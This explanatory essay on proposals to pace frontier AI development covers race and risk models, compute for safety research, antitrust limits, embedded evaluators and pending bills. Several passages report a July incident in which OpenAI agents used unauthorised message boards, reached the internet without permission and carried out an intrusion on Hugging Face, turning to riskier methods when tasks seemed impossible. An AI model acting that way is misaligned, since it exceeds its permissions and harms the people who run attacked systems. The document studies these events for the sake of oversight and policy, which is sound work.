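The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in 2023, but no company paused. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little then because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them could teach researchers little about the alignment of more advanced models.

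This is a good reason to think alignment research would have gained little from a pause in 2023. But governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which requires studying a powerful model. Laws and inspectors were both still in short supply three years later.

### Supporters and critics

Three rivals agreed with Amodei within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Many of their employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,386 people at frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

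One of the critics' three main objections was that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up, as David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, warned. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Trump, who also wants to stay ahead of China, wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Amodei partly accepts this objection. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because a longer delay would let the Chinese projects pull ahead.

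Others doubt the danger. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" two days after Amodei's essay, according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had argued for years that language models lack the understanding and planning ability that such fears assume. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against LeCun's view, because the agents planned and divided up work over several days, but it doesn't show that an AI takeover is near.

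Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also questioned Amodei about his warnings at the White House, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang told a conference the industry needed no new laws or regulations and should run as fast as it could. Nvidia sells the processors that AI companies use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Those who want a slowdown have commercial interests too, since rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors.

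Sacks made this last charge directly when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". They have partly met the challenge. OpenAI suspended training later that month, and Anthropic paused releases in November. However, OpenAI was responding to a fault it had just discovered, and pausing releases doesn't by itself slow development inside a company.

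### What would researchers do with more time?

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The investigation of the July incident shows some of what researchers can learn from current models. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. When a task seemed impossible, agents with a lot of reasoning time tended to try riskier methods instead of giving up. Developers can use this finding, for example by rewarding a model for reporting that it is stuck. OpenAI published the finding about five weeks after discovering the intrusion.

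But OpenAI could also have used what it already knew. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Better communication might have prevented the attack without slowing anything down, so this was partly waste.

How much a delay is worth depends on how fast safety knowledge grows. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the danger of catastrophe per month as

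$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here h is the monthly danger of having models of a given capability in use, v is the speed of progress, k is the danger added by each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress gives researchers more time to add to S before each new level of capability, but it also means more months at each level, and each month adds h. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, it would only increase the total danger.

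Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual pace reduces all later danger by about 8 percent, and a year by about 64 percent. Nobody has measured this rate. Gan chose it to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which Gan interprets as a 12-month pause cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The main scenario also keeps the rate constant. If Amodei is right that researchers learn much more from capable models, the rate should rise as models improve, and researchers would learn more from a month gained later than from a month gained now.

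### Moving computing power to safety research

Safety researchers also need computing power, which developers could otherwise use to serve customers or build stronger AI. Gan's model covers 18 months at one company, from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The table compares the assumed starting split of computing power with one that shifts computing power from customers to safety.

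| Use of computing power | Starting split | Customers give up some |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 50% |
| Safety research | 5% | 14.8% |
| Customers | 45% | 35.2% |

Every new capability still arrives on the same date, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over the whole period. If the company does more of the extra safety work early, with the same total loss to customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent.

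The 75 percent figure is an assumption in the AI Futures Project's example, not an estimate based on data. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the same policy reduces it to 14 percent. In both cases the policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard, so by the same reasoning a starting risk of 5 percent would fall to between 2 and 3 percent.

Safety research gets almost three times as much computing power under the constant split in the table, but in the model learning is only 36 percent faster. This is because Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because it comes from studying models already in use, and that the rest has diminishing returns. The advice to start early also depends on the constant rate of learning, and would be weaker if safety research became much more productive as models improved.

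Taking the computing power from capability research instead of from customers would delay better models but give safety researchers more time. In Gan's model, this removes 25 percent more danger per unit of computing power moved. It also postpones when the company can finish its research and give the spare processors to customers. Which source is better depends mainly on how many of those processors customers could use. At one frontier developer, at least 73 percent of spending on computing in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that a company like that gives up less by taking the computing power from capability research.

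Companies have so far made only limited commitments. OpenAI pledged in 2023 that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligence. Gan cites an Anthropic figure that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research computing in one week of 2026. The AI Futures Project has proposed a legal minimum for safety research, but this would be hard to enforce. A cloud provider can see whether a company is training a model or running one, but can't easily tell safety research from capability research, and some projects are both.

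*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) makes a more speculative proposal: a voluntary broker that would help companies share data and computing power, charge them for the danger this adds, and spend the money on alignment research. The same difficulty arises here. In the paper's model, if too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable, expanding the scheme doesn't fix the problem.

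### Would rivals slow down too?

In most race models, each company chooses its level of caution once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. There is no danger until either company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, after which a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

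A simplified case shows what the companies gain from pacing. Suppose their profits grow at a yearly rate G if both race, and at the slower rate gG if both stay level with safety knowledge. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits and λ the yearly risk of disaster while racing, which stays constant here. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth

$$V_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{r - G + \lambda}, \qquad V_{\text{pace}} = \frac{1}{r - gG}$$

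Both companies prefer pacing if λ is greater than (1 − g)G. In an invented example, racing makes profits grow by 20 percent a year (G = 0.2) and safety knowledge advances at half the top speed (g = 0.5). Pacing gives up 10 percentage points of growth, so it is better for both companies if the risk from racing (λ) is more than 10 percent a year.

Even then, one company might do better by racing ahead while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that this temptation leads companies to race when the danger is low, and that only pacing is stable when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Public statements like those of September could help in that middle range if rivals believe them. The companies in the model agree about the size of the danger, but real companies may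 not.

Pacing is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress. A company that develops a model in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models would reduce this advantage.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about voluntary restraint. In this second model, three racing companies reach the most capable AI in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three and served their joint interests would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, reduces the risk only to about 54 percent.

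The latest joint commitment doesn't limit speed either. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but no penalties. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could make individual AI models safer, though. As in Gan's other model, the numbers depend on assumptions. Gan chose a value for the companies' eagerness to win that leads them to devote half of their computing power to capability research, so the model can't prove that real companies race for this reason.

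Gan's common rule would also conflict with the limit that Amodei accepts. It would delay the most capable AI by 51 months, but the AI Futures Project's example assumes that a rival could catch up in about 12 months. On that assumption, American companies could use less than a quarter of the delay without China's participation.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements Amodei has in mind. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. These are all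 proposals, and a speed limit would be much harder to verify than a missile count.

### Is it legal to agree on a pause?

American companies that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors but usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. A joint pause looks very much like such an agreement.

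A company can pause alone without legal trouble, because it has made no agreement with other companies. A joint pause would work better with binding promises, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and a common auditor would be easier to defend, though still risky. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that price competition would endanger the public.

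Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. This is true of measures a company can take alone, such as improving its monitoring or admitting outside evaluators, but it is much less clear for an agreement among companies to limit how fast they develop AI.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors when Felstead wrote in June. In new guidance, the agencies could specify when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause. But the guidance would not bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages. A law that required developers to stop at specified levels of capability would remove most of the problem, because developers who stopped to comply with it would not be conspiring. Felstead doesn't want a general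 exemption, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies are unlikely to keep to a slower pace if they can't check that their rivals are doing the same. Of the steps in Amodei's plan, companies have made the most progress on the first, embedded evaluators. METR had tested a version of the idea for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that they used internally.

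In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

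Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners act for a public authority, and a bank can't send them away or redact their findings, whereas AI evaluators have only the access a company agrees to give them. Mills also reports distrust of some evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share some of its funders.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows how much the terms matter. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and did not pay them. But almost all of this material covered a single week in July, and agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI had made it unlikely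 to happen again.

Evaluators can influence what a company tells the public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research, it expected the company to change the public version and promised another review if the changes affected its opinion.

METR's verdict was more worrying. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker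 than it appeared.

If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capability, that reason weakens with each stronger model. This supports Amodei's case for pacing better than the July incident does, because it concerns what developers can show about their models in general. METR learned some of this only from material that was not available to the public.

### What only a government can require

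None of the evaluators can order a company to stop, but three proposals in Congress would give a public body that power. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
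|---|---|
| Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan. Its evaluators would work for the government, and a legal speed limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning and as long as the whole period in Gan's racing scenario. Without enough skilled staff, a new regulator's deadlines would just cut reviews short, as deadlines seem to have done for some drugs.

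Politics could delay it further. The bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses but will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters, but told foreign leaders two weeks later that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026).

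Anthropic's lobbying has given the critics some support. In October, The Next Web reported that the company had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it proved in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws.

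The monthly risk limit in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further than the bills and would rely on outside assessors to estimate each company's risk. The group admits that this would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to carry out competently. A monthly limit also doesn't cap total risk. A company that stayed at 1 percent a month would run a risk of about 17 percent over 18 months and 50 percent over 69 months. To keep total risk below a given level, the monthly limit has to be lower if development takes longer.

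### Defences outside the AI companies

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) think the debate neglects another option. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they argue that AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. By resilience they mean the ability to withstand and recover from attacks or failures, for example by repairing weak software and keeping backups.

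The July incident supports their view. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm. Better security at the company under attack would have limited the damage whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI also expects other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. A pacing agreement among a few American companies would not stop people from misusing those models, but stronger defences would help against all of them.

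Resilience also avoids several obstacles to pacing. A hospital or software company can improve its defences without an antitrust exemption, a treaty with China or a rival's promise to slow down. Resilience still takes money and time, and pacing could provide some of that time. Resilience is least useful against a permanent loss of control, because recovery requires people who can still shut the system out.
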